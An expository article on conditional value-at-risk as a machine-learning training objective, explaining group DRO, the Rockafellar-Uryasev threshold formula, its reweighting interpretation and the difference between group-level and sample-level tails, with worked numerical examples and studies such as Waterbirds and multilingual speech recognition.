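# Conditional value-at-risk as a training objective for the worst-off data groups, and how smoothing makes it trainable by gradient descent

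## How can a model with a good average loss fail some groups?

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is a training objective that concentrates on the data where a model does worst. The usual objective is the average loss over all the data. A model can do well on that average and still transcribe some languages or classify some kinds of photographs badly. CVaR is one of several remedies researchers have proposed.

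### Training on the average

A model turns an input x, such as a speech recording, into an output, such as a transcript. The output depends on the model's parameters, a set of adjustable numbers written together as θ. Large networks can have billions of them. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) compares the output with the correct answer y and returns a number that is close to zero for a good output and larger for a worse one.

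Average-case training chooses θ to minimise the mean loss over the n training examples. Textbooks call it empirical risk minimisation:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

The standard search method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving every parameter against its slope lowers the loss if the step is small enough, and training repeats this many thousands of times. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so each step instead uses the average gradient over a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples (a few dozen, say). This average is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the full gradient.

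A group is any part of the data that somebody has reason to track separately: the speakers of one language, the patients of one hospital, the photographs with a certain background. Suppose there are K groups and group g has n_g examples. Its group loss, R_g(θ), is the mean loss on those examples alone. Sorting the examples by group turns the average-case objective into a weighted sum:

(1/n) · Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) = Σ_g (n_g/n) · R_g(θ)

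The gradient splits up in the same way, so each group's gradient is weighted by its share of the data, however high its loss is.

### Ten groups and one average

Take a model with ten groups, each holding a tenth of the data. Call it model A.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

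The mean loss is 0.302. Eight of the ten groups have a lower loss than that, while group 10 has about three times the mean. A model with a loss of 0.302 on every group would have the same average, so average-case training doesn't favor either model. Halving the loss of group 10, from 0.90 to 0.45, would lower the mean by 0.045, and so would lowering the loss of each of the other nine groups by 0.05. If the second change is easier to reach, gradient descent will tend to produce it.

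So far, the groups have been equal in size. If group 10 instead makes up 1% of the data and the other nine share the rest equally, the average loss drops to 0.242, although no group's loss has changed. Halving group 10's loss now lowers the average by only 0.0045, about as much as lowering each other group's loss by 0.005.

The group shares also determine where training settles. At a minimum of the average loss, the groups' gradients, weighted by their shares, sum to zero. If group 10 has a 1% share, its gradient must then be 99 times as long as the average gradient over the rest of the data and point the opposite way, unless both are zero. A small change to θ may well help group 10 a great deal, but average-case training won't make that change if it would slightly raise the other groups' loss.

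The well-known Waterbirds benchmark shows the effect in a real network. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds and trained image classifiers to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the dataset appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land, so about 69% of mini-batches of 32 images would contain none of them. A classifier that relies on the background will misclassify these images even though it classifies nearly all the training images correctly.

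Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to minimize average loss, with a strong penalty on large parameter values that kept it from fitting every training image. Its training accuracy was 97.6% overall but 35.7% on the worst group. On new images, the figures were 95.7% and 21.3%. Without the strong penalty, the network fitted every group in training perfectly, but its accuracy on new images was 97.3% overall and 60.0% on the worst group. This second shortfall arose because the network generalized poorly to that group's new images, not because training sacrificed the group for a better average.

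Misleading shortcuts of this kind also occur in text. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes software that flags toxic comments. In the training data, mentions of certain demographic groups are correlated with toxicity, so models trained to minimize average loss do poorly on harmless comments that mention those groups.

### A speech recogniser for 1,600 languages

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent large-scale example, a speech recognition system from Meta that transcribes more than 1,600 languages. The paper reports the system's character error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra characters per hundred in the correct transcript. This rate can be averaged over groups in the same way as the training loss, although it is not what training minimises.

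The largest model has an average error rate of 7.1% across 1,570 languages. The average is 3.1% for the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of training speech and 18.0% for the 546 languages with under 10 hours. The error rate is below 10% for 236 of the 249 languages in the first group, but for only 195 of the 546 in the second.

Keren and colleagues ran an experiment with a smaller model that bears on how much of this gap comes from the weights in the average and how much from the scarcity of recordings. During training they drew each language with probability proportional to its share of the data raised to a power β, and they sampled the source collections the same way. Setting β = 1 pools all the data, as average-case training does, while β = 0 gives every language in a collection the same chance of being drawn.

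| Languages | Error, pooled data (β = 1) | Error, equal chances (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours of speech | 6.75% | 6.28% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 8.09% | 6.12% |
| Under 10 hours | 26.40% | 21.14% |

Weighting the languages so that each had an equal chance in training lowered error on the smallest languages by more than five points, without raising average error on the largest ones. But error rose from 3.20% to 3.86% on one collection covering eight languages, and equal chances also did worse than milder settings on the noisier recordings. The final models use one of these milder settings.

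But the gap only shrank from nearly 20 points with pooled data to about 15 with equal chances. Balancing the groups by size cannot close the rest, because a group can be hard for reasons other than its size. In Model A, for example, the groups are already equal in size, and group 10 still has a loss of 0.90.

Other systems are also uneven, to different degrees. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) describes a speech recogniser for the languages of India with a word error rate of 9.5% for Garo and 93.9% for Nyishi, the lowest and highest rates reported. Nyishi has no related language with plenty of training data. The gap between languages has nearly closed among the strongest text models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports scores on a translated exam as a percentage of each model's own English score. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 98.5% in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 87.0% in Yoruba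 and 98.1% in Spanish. This would fit the idea that a model with less capacity has to make larger trade-offs between groups, though Anthropic gives no cause.

### Training on the worst group alone

If weights based on size are not enough, the weights can depend on the losses themselves. The extreme version of this is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of the single worst group:

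minimise over θ: max_g R_g(θ)

Earlier researchers had proposed group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the largest group loss. Sagawa and colleagues studied it in large neural networks and gave it a practical training algorithm. It is called distributionally robust because it protects against changes in the proportions of the groups. Suppose the data a model is used on mixes the same groups in unknown proportions q_1, …, q_K. The model's average loss is then Σ_g q_g · R_g(θ), where R_g(θ) is its loss on group g. This average is highest when all the data comes from the worst group, so a model with a low maximum group loss has a low average loss on every mixture, as long as its loss on each group is the same in use as in training.

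For model A, the group DRO objective is 0.90, which is group 10's loss. The other nine losses could all rise to 0.89 without changing it. If group 10's loss also fell to 0.89, the objective would improve, even though the mean loss had nearly tripled.

That case is exaggerated, but a milder form is common, because some groups have a loss that no choice of θ can reduce much. Their recordings may be noisy, or their labels inconsistent. Suppose the loss of group 10 cannot fall below 0.85. Then group DRO can gain at most 0.05. Group 9, at 0.60, might have much more room to improve, but it gets no weight.

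The training algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At every update, it multiplies that weight by exp(η · R_g), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The parameters then take a gradient step on the weighted losses. If model A starts with equal weights and η = 0.01, and its losses stay constant, then after 1,000 updates group 10 has e³, or about 20, times the weight of group 9, and nearly 95% of the total. With that much weight on group 10, training will lower the group's loss if it can, and the weight then shifts to another group. Otherwise, the weight stays on group 10.

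In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers on small sets of languages and found that group DRO kept nearly all the weight on one language for long stretches. A high loss did not always mean poor recognition, because the standard loss for these models grows with the length of a recording. Spanish, which had many long recordings, drew a large weight although it was among the languages the models recognised best. Across 14 combinations of model and data, group DRO always raised the average error compared with ordinary training. The error on the worst language rose in seven of them and fell in the other seven, including one where the error for Japanese dropped from 90.0% to 62.2%.

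The average loss of a small group is also hard to estimate precisely. The uncertainty in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the estimate for a group of 56 is ten times as uncertain as for a group of 5,600 with the same spread. Taking the maximum across groups makes this worse, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. *SraVaani 1.0* excludes languages with under six minutes of test speech from its evaluation, because at that size a handful of utterances can shift the error rate by tens of points.

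Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that the few training examples from a minority group may not represent the group. If they don't, a low worst-group training loss is weak evidence that the model will do well on that group. Sagawa and colleagues had already seen a sign of this on Waterbirds, where the accuracy of one of their group DRO models dropped between training and test by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest.

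One compromise is to train on several of the worst groups together. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) averages the k highest group losses so that a single outlier can no longer dominate the objective. CVaR generalizes this idea. It is the mean of the worst fraction α of the losses, where the person training the model chooses α, the tail fraction. With α = 1 it equals the plain average, and with ten equal groups and α = 0.1 it equals the group DRO objective, so model A's objective can range from 0.302 to 0.90 depending on α.

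## What is conditional value-at-risk, and what does its threshold do?

CVaR comes from finance, where a loss is the money a portfolio might lose and a quantile is the usual summary of how large that loss could be. The p-quantile of a set of losses is the smallest number z such that at least a share p of the losses are at or below z. Banks call this quantile value-at-risk. For a tail fraction α, q denotes the (1 − α)-quantile. Finance papers usually give the level 1 − α rather than α, so their common values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to α = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01.

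With α = 0.2, model A has q = 0.30, because eight of its ten groups have a loss of 0.30 or less. If group 10's loss rose from 0.90 to 9.00, q would still be 0.30. The quantile marks where the tail begins but does not measure how bad the losses in the tail are. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, illustrates this with 100,000 possible outcomes for earthquake damage in greater Vancouver over 50 years. The 0.9-quantile of the damage is 4.39 billion Canadian dollars, which makes the region look fairly resilient, but the mean of the worst tenth is 28.92 billion.

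A quantile is also a poor thing to minimise. In another of Royset's examples, two independent investments each lose two dollars per dollar invested with probability 0.1 and gain one dollar with probability 0.9. An investor who minimises the 0.9-quantile of the loss puts everything into one of them, because a loss with a probability of exactly 10% doesn't affect that quantile. An investor who minimises the mean of the worst tenth of outcomes splits the money equally, which reduces the chance of losing two dollars per dollar from 10% to 1%.

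The quantile's insensitivity to extreme values can be useful, though. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that quantile estimates are statistically more stable than CVaR estimates, and that a poor model of the tail can make CVaR perform worse on new data.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999, published in the Journal of Risk in 2000) introduced the name CVaR and a practical way to minimise it. The paper defined CVaR as the mean loss given that the loss is at least q. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and superquantile. According to Royset, the inventors of "superquantile" chose the term to free the concept from financial vocabulary. Machine learning researchers have applied CVaR to groups as well as to single examples. *Fairness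 risk measures* (2019), for instance, uses it to build a fairness objective that aims to keep the average losses of subgroups close together.

### When the quantile falls on a loss

The 1999 definition assumes that losses vary continuously, so that no single value has a positive probability. A list of ten group losses does not meet that assumption. With α = 0.25, the tail of model A should contain two and a half groups. The quantile is 0.30, which is group 8's loss. The losses strictly above 0.30 average 0.75 but cover only two groups, while the losses at or above 0.30 average 0.60 and cover three.

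Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, settled the matter by splitting the loss at the boundary. Losses above q count in full, and the loss at q counts only as far as the tail needs filling. If P(loss > q) is the share of losses above q, then for K equally weighted groups

CVaR = (1/α) · [ (1/K) · Σ_{R_g > q} R_g + (α − P(loss > q)) · q ]

For model A at α = 0.25, the two worst groups make up 0.2 of the total, and the remaining 0.05 is half of group 8's 0.1 share. CVaR is therefore (0.09 + 0.06 + 0.05 · 0.30) / 0.25 = 0.66, which lies between the simple means of the worst two and worst three groups. Groups 10 and 9 each have a weight of 2/5, and group 8 has 1/5. Sarykalin and colleagues get the same weights in an example with six equally likely scenarios and a tail that covers two and a half of them. They note that many people mistakenly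 think CVaR is the mean of the outcomes above the quantile.

The difference also appears in real data. Uryasev's *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)* describes a portfolio of 30 stocks meant to track a share index over 600 trading days. The loss is the amount by which the portfolio lags the index. At α = 0.1, the tail should hold 60 days. The loss was above the quantile on 54 days and equal to it on 14 more, so the tail includes the equivalent of six of those 14. CVaR is 0.50%, while the two simple means are 0.46% and 0.54%.

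Splitting also removes jumps. In model A, the mean of the losses strictly above the quantile jumps from 0.75 to 0.90 as α falls just below 0.2, because the quantile moves from group 8's loss to group 9's. CVaR instead rises continuously, reaching 0.758 at α = 0.19.

### The threshold formula

Anyone who wants to use this definition in training must first sort the losses and find q, and q moves whenever θ changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's main contribution was a formula that makes this step unnecessary:

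CVaR = min over c of F(c), where F(c) = c + (1/α) · E[max(0, loss − c)]

Here E[·] is the mean over all losses, and max(0, loss − c) is the amount by which a loss exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. The threshold c can be any number.

Royset explains the formula through a firm that faces an uncertain future cost. The firm can set aside c dollars now, and each dollar of cost above this reserve counts 1/α times as much as a dollar spent today. If α = 0.2, that factor is five, so adding a dollar to the reserve is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is more than one in five. The best reserve is therefore the 0.8-quantile of the cost.

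The proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose c rises by a tiny amount δ. The first term of F rises by δ. The excess of every loss above c falls by δ, and the other excesses stay at zero, so the mean excess falls by δ · P(loss > c). The slope of F is therefore

1 − P(loss > c)/α

The slope of F is negative when more than a share α of the losses lie above c, so raising c lowers F, and positive when less than α lies above. As c grows, the share above it can only shrink, so the slope never decreases and F is convex. F reaches its minimum at the quantile q, where the share above c crosses α.

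The minimum value of F is the mean of the tail. If exactly a share α of the losses lies above q, their mean excess over q is their mean minus q. Averaging the excess over all the losses multiplies this by α, which the factor 1/α in F cancels. So F(q) = q + (mean of the tail − q), which is the mean of the tail. If the boundary of the tail falls within a loss, the split definition gives the same result, because the part of the tail that equals q has no excess.

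For model A with α = 0.2, F(c) is c plus half the total excess of the ten groups:

| c | Groups above c | Total excess | F(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.27 | 0.835 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

CVaR is 0.75, the mean of 0.60 and 0.90. Every threshold c from 0.30 to 0.60 gives this value. Exactly two groups lie above any threshold inside that gap, so the slope there is 1 − 0.2/0.2 = 0. The slope is 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5 just above c = 0.20, and +0.5 at c = 0.80.

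With α = 0.25, F has no flat stretch. Its slope is −0.2 just below c = 0.30, where three groups lie above the threshold, and +0.2 just above it, where only two do. The minimum is therefore at exactly c = 0.30, where F = 0.30 + 0.4 · 0.90 = 0.66. F has a kink at this point and no single slope, which is awkward for gradient descent.

The flat stretch at α = 0.2 means that the best threshold may be very sensitive to the data even when CVaR is not. If groups 9 and 10 together made up 19.9% of the total weight instead of 20%, the best c would be 0.30. At 20.1% it would be 0.60, but CVaR would hardly change, from 0.748 to 0.751. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves this more generally. When very few losses lie near the quantile, an arbitrarily small change in the loss distribution can make the best threshold jump, and a larger sample doesn't prevent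 this. The paper also derives how an unstable threshold can affect the choice of model. A trained value of c therefore describes a model less reliably than its CVaR does.

### Training the model and the threshold together

So far θ has been fixed. Training has to find the θ with the lowest CVaR, and each CVaR is itself a minimum over c. Minimising over c for every θ and then over θ gives the same result as minimising over both at once, so the training problem becomes

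minimise over θ and c: c + (1/(αK)) · Σ_g max(0, R_g(θ) − c)

The threshold can now be trained along with the model's parameters. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) uses the same form for a model's losses on single data points, replacing K with the number of points.

The threshold c determines which groups the model trains on. A group whose loss is below c adds nothing to the gradient with respect to θ, while each group above c adds its own gradient times 1/(αK). The losses also move the threshold. If c is 0.20 in model A and α is 0.2, the model trains on five groups instead of two. The objective's slope in c is then −1.5, so gradient descent raises c until no more than two groups are left above it. If training lowers the losses of those groups far enough, the slope turns positive and c comes down again.

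A badly placed threshold does limited harm in the meantime, because the objective F is at least CVaR for every c. F is therefore an upper bound on the mean loss of the tail. At c = 0.20, the bound is 0.835 and the true mean is 0.75.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also showed that the formula preserves convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and any local minimum of such a function is a global one. If every loss is convex in θ, then loss − c is convex in θ and c together. Applying max(0, ·) keeps it convex because that function is convex and never decreases, and averaging also preserves convexity. The joint problem is therefore convex, just like average-case training with the same losses. If the losses are linear in θ, as in many portfolio problems, it reduces to a linear program, for which fast solvers exist.

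Rockafellar and Uryasev checked the method on a portfolio of large-company stocks, government bonds and small-company stocks. They modelled the returns as normally distributed because the portfolio with the lowest CVaR then also has the lowest variance, and they could compute that portfolio separately. They minimised over the portfolio and the threshold together, using 20,000 sampled outcomes spread evenly over the distribution. The resulting CVaR was within 0.6% of the correct value at α = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01.

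A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee about local minima doesn't apply to it. But replacing the two nested minimisations with a single joint one doesn't require convexity, so it is valid for any model.

### CVaR as a limit on reweighting

Group DRO protects against every possible mixture of the groups, and CVaR protects against a narrower range of them. Let each of the K groups start with a weight of 1/K, and allow new weights w_g that are not negative, sum to 1 and never exceed 1/α times the original weight. CVaR is the highest mean loss that any such reweighting can produce:

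CVaR = max over w of Σ_g w_g · R_g, with 0 ≤ w_g ≤ 1/(αK) and Σ_g w_g = 1

This follows from the threshold formula in a few steps. Take any allowed weights and any c. Because the weights sum to 1,

Σ_g w_g · R_g = c + Σ_g w_g · (R_g − c)

Replacing the negative differences by zero cannot lower the right-hand side, and neither can then raising every weight to its cap of 1/(αK). The result is F(c). Every allowed mean is therefore at most F(c) for every c, and so at most the minimum of F, which is CVaR.

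The weighted mean reaches that limit when every group above q gets the full cap, the groups below q get nothing, and the group at q gets the remaining weight. With these weights and c = q, neither replacement changes anything. In model A with α = 0.25, the cap is 0.4, so groups 10 and 9 each get 0.4 and group 8 gets the remaining 0.2. The weighted mean is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.66, as before.

Royset describes the equivalence through two decision makers who always reach the same assessment. One trusts the data but wants to avoid high losses, so compares CVaRs. The other cares only about the average loss but suspects that the proportions in the data are wrong, so computes the average under the worst proportions the cap allows. For model A with α = 0.2, the cap is 0.5, so the mean loss is at most 0.75 on any mixture in which no group makes up more than half of the data, provided each group's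 loss stays the same.

The cap also distinguishes CVaR from group DRO when one group's loss cannot be reduced. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) point out in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* that if α is well above the share of such outlier groups, the tail must include other groups. In model A with α = 0.2, lowering group 9's loss from 0.60 to 0.40 lowers the objective from 0.75 to 0.65, even if group 10 cannot improve. Group 10 still gets half of the weight, however, so the cap reduces its influence without removing it.

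### From the average to the worst group

At α = 1 the cap equals the original weight. No group can gain weight, so none can lose any, and CVaR is the plain average. The threshold formula gives the same result, because any c at or below the lowest loss is optimal, and c cancels out when it is subtracted from every loss. At α = 1/K the cap is 1, so the worst group can take all the weight, and CVaR is the group DRO objective. For model A, CVaR takes the following values between these two settings of α.

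| α | Best c | Weight of group 10 | Weight of group 9 | Weight of group 8 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 or less | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.302 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.454 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

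When α = k/K for a whole number k, CVaR is the mean of the k highest group losses, which is the objective Zhang and colleagues use.

Lowering α below 1/K changes nothing, since the worst group already has all the weight. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) gives the example of four equally weighted groups and a 5% tail. The worst group alone more than fills the tail, so CVaR equals that group's loss. The small tail fractions customary in finance suit thousands of scenarios, but with four groups, any α of 0.25 or less is equivalent to group DRO.

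A recent medical application is close to this limit. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) adds two CVaR penalties to its training objective, one over three patient cohorts and one over five categories of other illnesses. Both use a tail fraction of 0.3. When all five categories are present in a mini-batch, the tail holds one and a half of them, so the worst category has a weight of two thirds and the second worst has a weight of one third. When all three cohorts are present, the tail holds less than one cohort, so the exact CVaR is the loss of the worst cohort alone.

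The penalty in that study differs slightly from the exact CVaR because the researchers set its threshold to a quantile interpolated between neighbouring group losses, instead of finding the threshold that minimises F. For three cohorts, this puts c 40% of the way from the second-highest loss to the highest, whereas the best threshold is the highest loss. With that c, the formula gives the worst cohort's loss plus one fifteenth of the gap between that loss and the second-highest. The penalty is too high rather than too low because F is larger than CVaR at any threshold that does not minimise it.

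## Which groups does the tail contain?

The threshold formula works for any list of losses, and researchers use the name CVaR for two versions of it. Group-level CVaR uses the K group losses, as in model A, so every training example needs a group label. Sample-level CVaR uses the losses of the n individual examples, ℓ_1 to ℓ_n, with ℓ_i replacing R_g and n replacing K in the formula, and needs no group labels. At α = 0.2, group-level CVaR trains on the worst fifth of the groups, while sample-level CVaR trains on the worst fifth of the examples, whatever groups they belong to.

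### The tail over labelled groups

Robert Williamson and Aditya Menon argue for group-level CVaR in *Fairness risk measures*. They call a model perfectly fair if all groups have the same average loss. Since real models fall short of that, they propose training on the mean of the group losses plus a penalty for unevenness. CVaR has this form, and its penalty is CVaR minus the mean. For model A at α = 0.2, the mean is 0.302 and the penalty is 0.448, so CVaR is 0.75.

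Williamson and Menon list seven conditions that such a measure should meet. For example, the measured risk of uneven losses must exceed their mean, and swapping the names of two equally weighted groups must not change it. They require convexity partly because it helps keep the training problem convex when the group losses are convex. They also argue that without convexity, splitting the population into finer subgroups could by itself reduce the measured risk.

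The standard deviation is a more familiar measure of unevenness, but adding it to the mean loss can penalise an improvement. Suppose two equal groups both have a loss of 0.2, and one group's loss drops to zero. The mean falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.1. The mean plus twice the standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.3, although neither group is worse off. CVaR can't penalise an improvement, because lowering a loss can't raise F(c) for any c.

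The two extremes of α correspond to two principles of justice. Training on the worst group alone follows John Rawls's maximin principle, which puts the worst-off first. Training on the average loss over equally weighted groups corresponds to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who could turn out to be a member of any group.

By default, Williamson and Menon weight each group by its share of the data, but they allow any other weights. They also point out that if every example is its own group, group-level CVaR becomes sample-level CVaR.

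### A guarantee without labels

Much of the work on training without group labels goes back to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). It studies services that retrain on their own users' data. If a minority gets poor results, some of its members leave, the next round of data contains fewer of them, and average-case training gives the group even less weight. Such services often don't ask users for demographic information, and it may be unclear in advance which groups need protection.

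Hashimoto and colleagues proved that an objective can bound the loss of every group above a chosen size without using group labels. Their objective is related to CVaR, but it squares the amount by which each example's loss exceeds the threshold. For groups that make up at most half of the data, sample-level CVaR gives a bound at least as tight, because it covers a narrower range of reweightings.

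The proof for CVaR takes two steps. Let group g hold n_g of the n examples, with n_g/n at least α. Then for any threshold c,

R_g = c + (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} (ℓ_i − c)
≤ c + (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} max(0, ℓ_i − c)
≤ c + (1/(αn)) · Σ_i max(0, ℓ_i − c)

The second line holds because replacing negative differences with zero cannot lower the sum. The third line holds because n_g is at least αn and the examples outside the group add no negative terms. The last expression is the sample-level F(c), so the group's mean loss is at most F(c) for every c. It is therefore at most the minimum of F, which is the sample-level CVaR.

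The guarantee covers any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, however the group is defined. Its members might share a dialect, a postcode or a trait that nobody has thought of yet. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes the guarantee as covering groups "pre-defined or not". Its example is hospitals that train a diagnostic model together without accurate records of patients' race, religion or sexual orientation.

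For a finite training set, *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) states that the worst group's loss is at most the mean of the αn largest losses. No smaller upper bound could hold for all groups of αn examples, since the examples with the αn largest losses are themselves such a group.

### Group-level CVaR is the lower of the two

Now weight each group by its share of the data, p_g = n_g/n. The threshold formula for the group level becomes

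F_group(c) = c + (1/α) · Σ_g p_g · max(0, R_g − c)

For any group and any c,

max(0, R_g − c) ≤ (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} max(0, ℓ_i − c)

On the left, losses below c cancel some of the excess from losses above c before the plus function applies, while on the right they count as zero. Multiplying by p_g and summing over the groups shows that F_group(c) is at most the sample-level F(c) at every threshold. The same holds for their minimum values, so group-level CVaR is never higher than sample-level CVaR. The two are equal if all examples within each group have the same loss.

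The argument also applies to partial splits. Dividing one group into two can raise the share-weighted CVaR but never lower it, which is the property Williamson and Menon wanted for finer partitions.

The inequality can fail when all groups have equal weight. In the version of model A where group 10 has 1% of the data and the other nine groups have 11% each, assume that every example has its group's loss. With equal weights and α = 0.1, group-level CVaR is group 10's loss, 0.90. The worst tenth of the examples consists of all of group 10, which is 1% of the data, and examples from group 9 that make up another 9%, so sample-level CVaR is (0.01 · 0.90 + 0.09 · 0.60)/0.1 = 0.63.

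Sample-level CVaR is again guaranteed to be at least as high as group-level CVaR only if its tail fraction shrinks to α · K · p_min, where p_min is the smallest group's share. Here that fraction is 0.01, and the worst 1% of examples do have a mean loss of 0.90. With group labels, one could instead weight each example by 1/(K · n_g), so that every group has the same total weight. The earlier proof then applies.

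### What each tail misses

Group-level CVaR depends only on group means, which can hide a badly served minority within a group. Suppose 90% of a group's examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other 10% have a loss of 2.0, so the group's mean is 0.29. If this group replaces group 7 in model A, it lies below the threshold at α = 0.2 and contributes nothing to the gradient, even though its worst tenth has more than twice the loss of group 10.

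If the loss does not vary within any of the other nine groups, the sample-level tail at α = 0.2 contains this badly served tenth (1% of the data), all of group 10 and most of group 9. Sample-level CVaR is then 0.82, compared with 0.75 at the group level.

Other measures that compare group averages share this weakness. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) uses an index that divides the inequality between individuals into two parts. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone had their group's mean outcome, and the within-group part is the rest. A method can reduce the differences between groups while making treatment within a group more uneven.

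*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) argues for the sample level in safety-critical uses, where large errors should be rare across the whole population, whatever their origin. It rejects taking a tail at each input and then averaging the tails, because small errors on most patients could then offset large errors on a few.

The sample level has the opposite weakness, because its tail may fill with hard examples from every group. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, and a fifth of the examples in each have wrong labels and a loss of 2.0 that no model can reduce. The remaining examples have a loss of 1.0 in group 10 and 0.1 in the other nine groups. The mean loss is then 1.2 in group 10 and 0.48 in each of the others.

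At α = 0.1, sample-level CVaR is 2.0 and the tail contains only mislabelled examples. No group that makes up 10% of the data can have a mean loss above 2.0, but this bound is loose for group 10. Halving the loss on group 10's correctly labelled examples would leave sample-level CVaR unchanged but reduce group-level CVaR from 1.2 to 0.8.

Hashimoto and colleagues describe a related worst case for their bound. A group with a low average loss may include a few members with very high losses, and these members may be as numerous as the smallest group the objective should protect. Training then focuses on the group that already does well on average. The researchers expect their bound to be tight when everyone within a group has the same loss.

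Groups smaller than α are a separate problem. The last step of the proof fails for them, and what remains is a much weaker bound, with q the (1 − α)-quantile of the example losses:

R_g ≤ q + (α/p_g) · (CVaR − q)

With α = 0.2, q = 0.30 and a sample-level CVaR of 0.75, a group with 2% of the data could have a mean loss as high as 4.8. Lowering α extends the guarantee to smaller groups but leaves fewer examples in the tail. In Waterbirds, covering the waterbirds on land would require an α of about 1.2%. The tail would then hold 56 images, and a few dozen mislabelled photographs could take up most of it.

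### Groups that share input features

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, propose a level between these two. They protect subpopulations that differ in their input features x, such as the type of text or the location of a photograph. For each input, they average the loss over the labels y that could go with it, which gives the expected loss r(x). They then take the CVaR of these expected losses, which amounts to treating each distinct input as a group weighted by its frequency. By the inequality for finer partitions, the result is never higher than sample-level CVaR and never lower than the share-weighted CVaR of any groups that x determines. Because r(x) averages over labels, an example no longer enters the tail just because its particular label gives it a high loss.

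Their toy problem shows the difference. A model predicts y as θ · x, and its loss is the absolute error. For 15% of the data, x lies between −1 and 0 and y is exactly −x. For the other 85%, x lies between 0 and 1 and y is x plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Average-case training chooses θ = 1, with a mean loss of 1.00 on the minority and 0.80 on the majority. At α = 0.15, this model's tail depends on the level as follows:

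| Tail over | CVaR | Share of the tail from the minority |
|---|---|---|
| The two labelled groups | 1.00 | 100% |
| Inputs, by expected loss | 1.16 | 60% |
| Single examples | 1.89 | 25% |

Three quarters of the sample-level tail is majority examples with large noise that no choice of θ can remove. Majority inputs have an expected loss of only 0.80, so the tail over inputs contains the minority inputs where the model is most wrong, and majority inputs make up the rest.

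Sample-level CVaR sometimes avoids this problem. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) examines mean estimation and linear regression on data from a hidden mixture of subpopulations. In both, as α shrinks, the solution moves from the average-case optimum towards the optimum for the worst subpopulation.

The feature-based version is hard to estimate because most inputs occur only once, so there is nothing to average. Some datasets have several labels per input, such as one used by Duchi and colleagues in which 13 people rated the similarity of each pair of words. With n inputs and m labels per input, the error in estimating the objective shrinks in proportion to 1/√n + 1/√m.

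When examples lack repeated labels, the estimator relies on the assumption that expected loss changes gradually with the features. It can move loss from one example to another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between their features, and then counts only the loss that still exceeds the threshold. An isolated high loss therefore largely disappears, while a cluster of high losses remains. The user has to choose how gradual to assume the change is. One extreme gives average-case training, and the other gives a sample-level objective.

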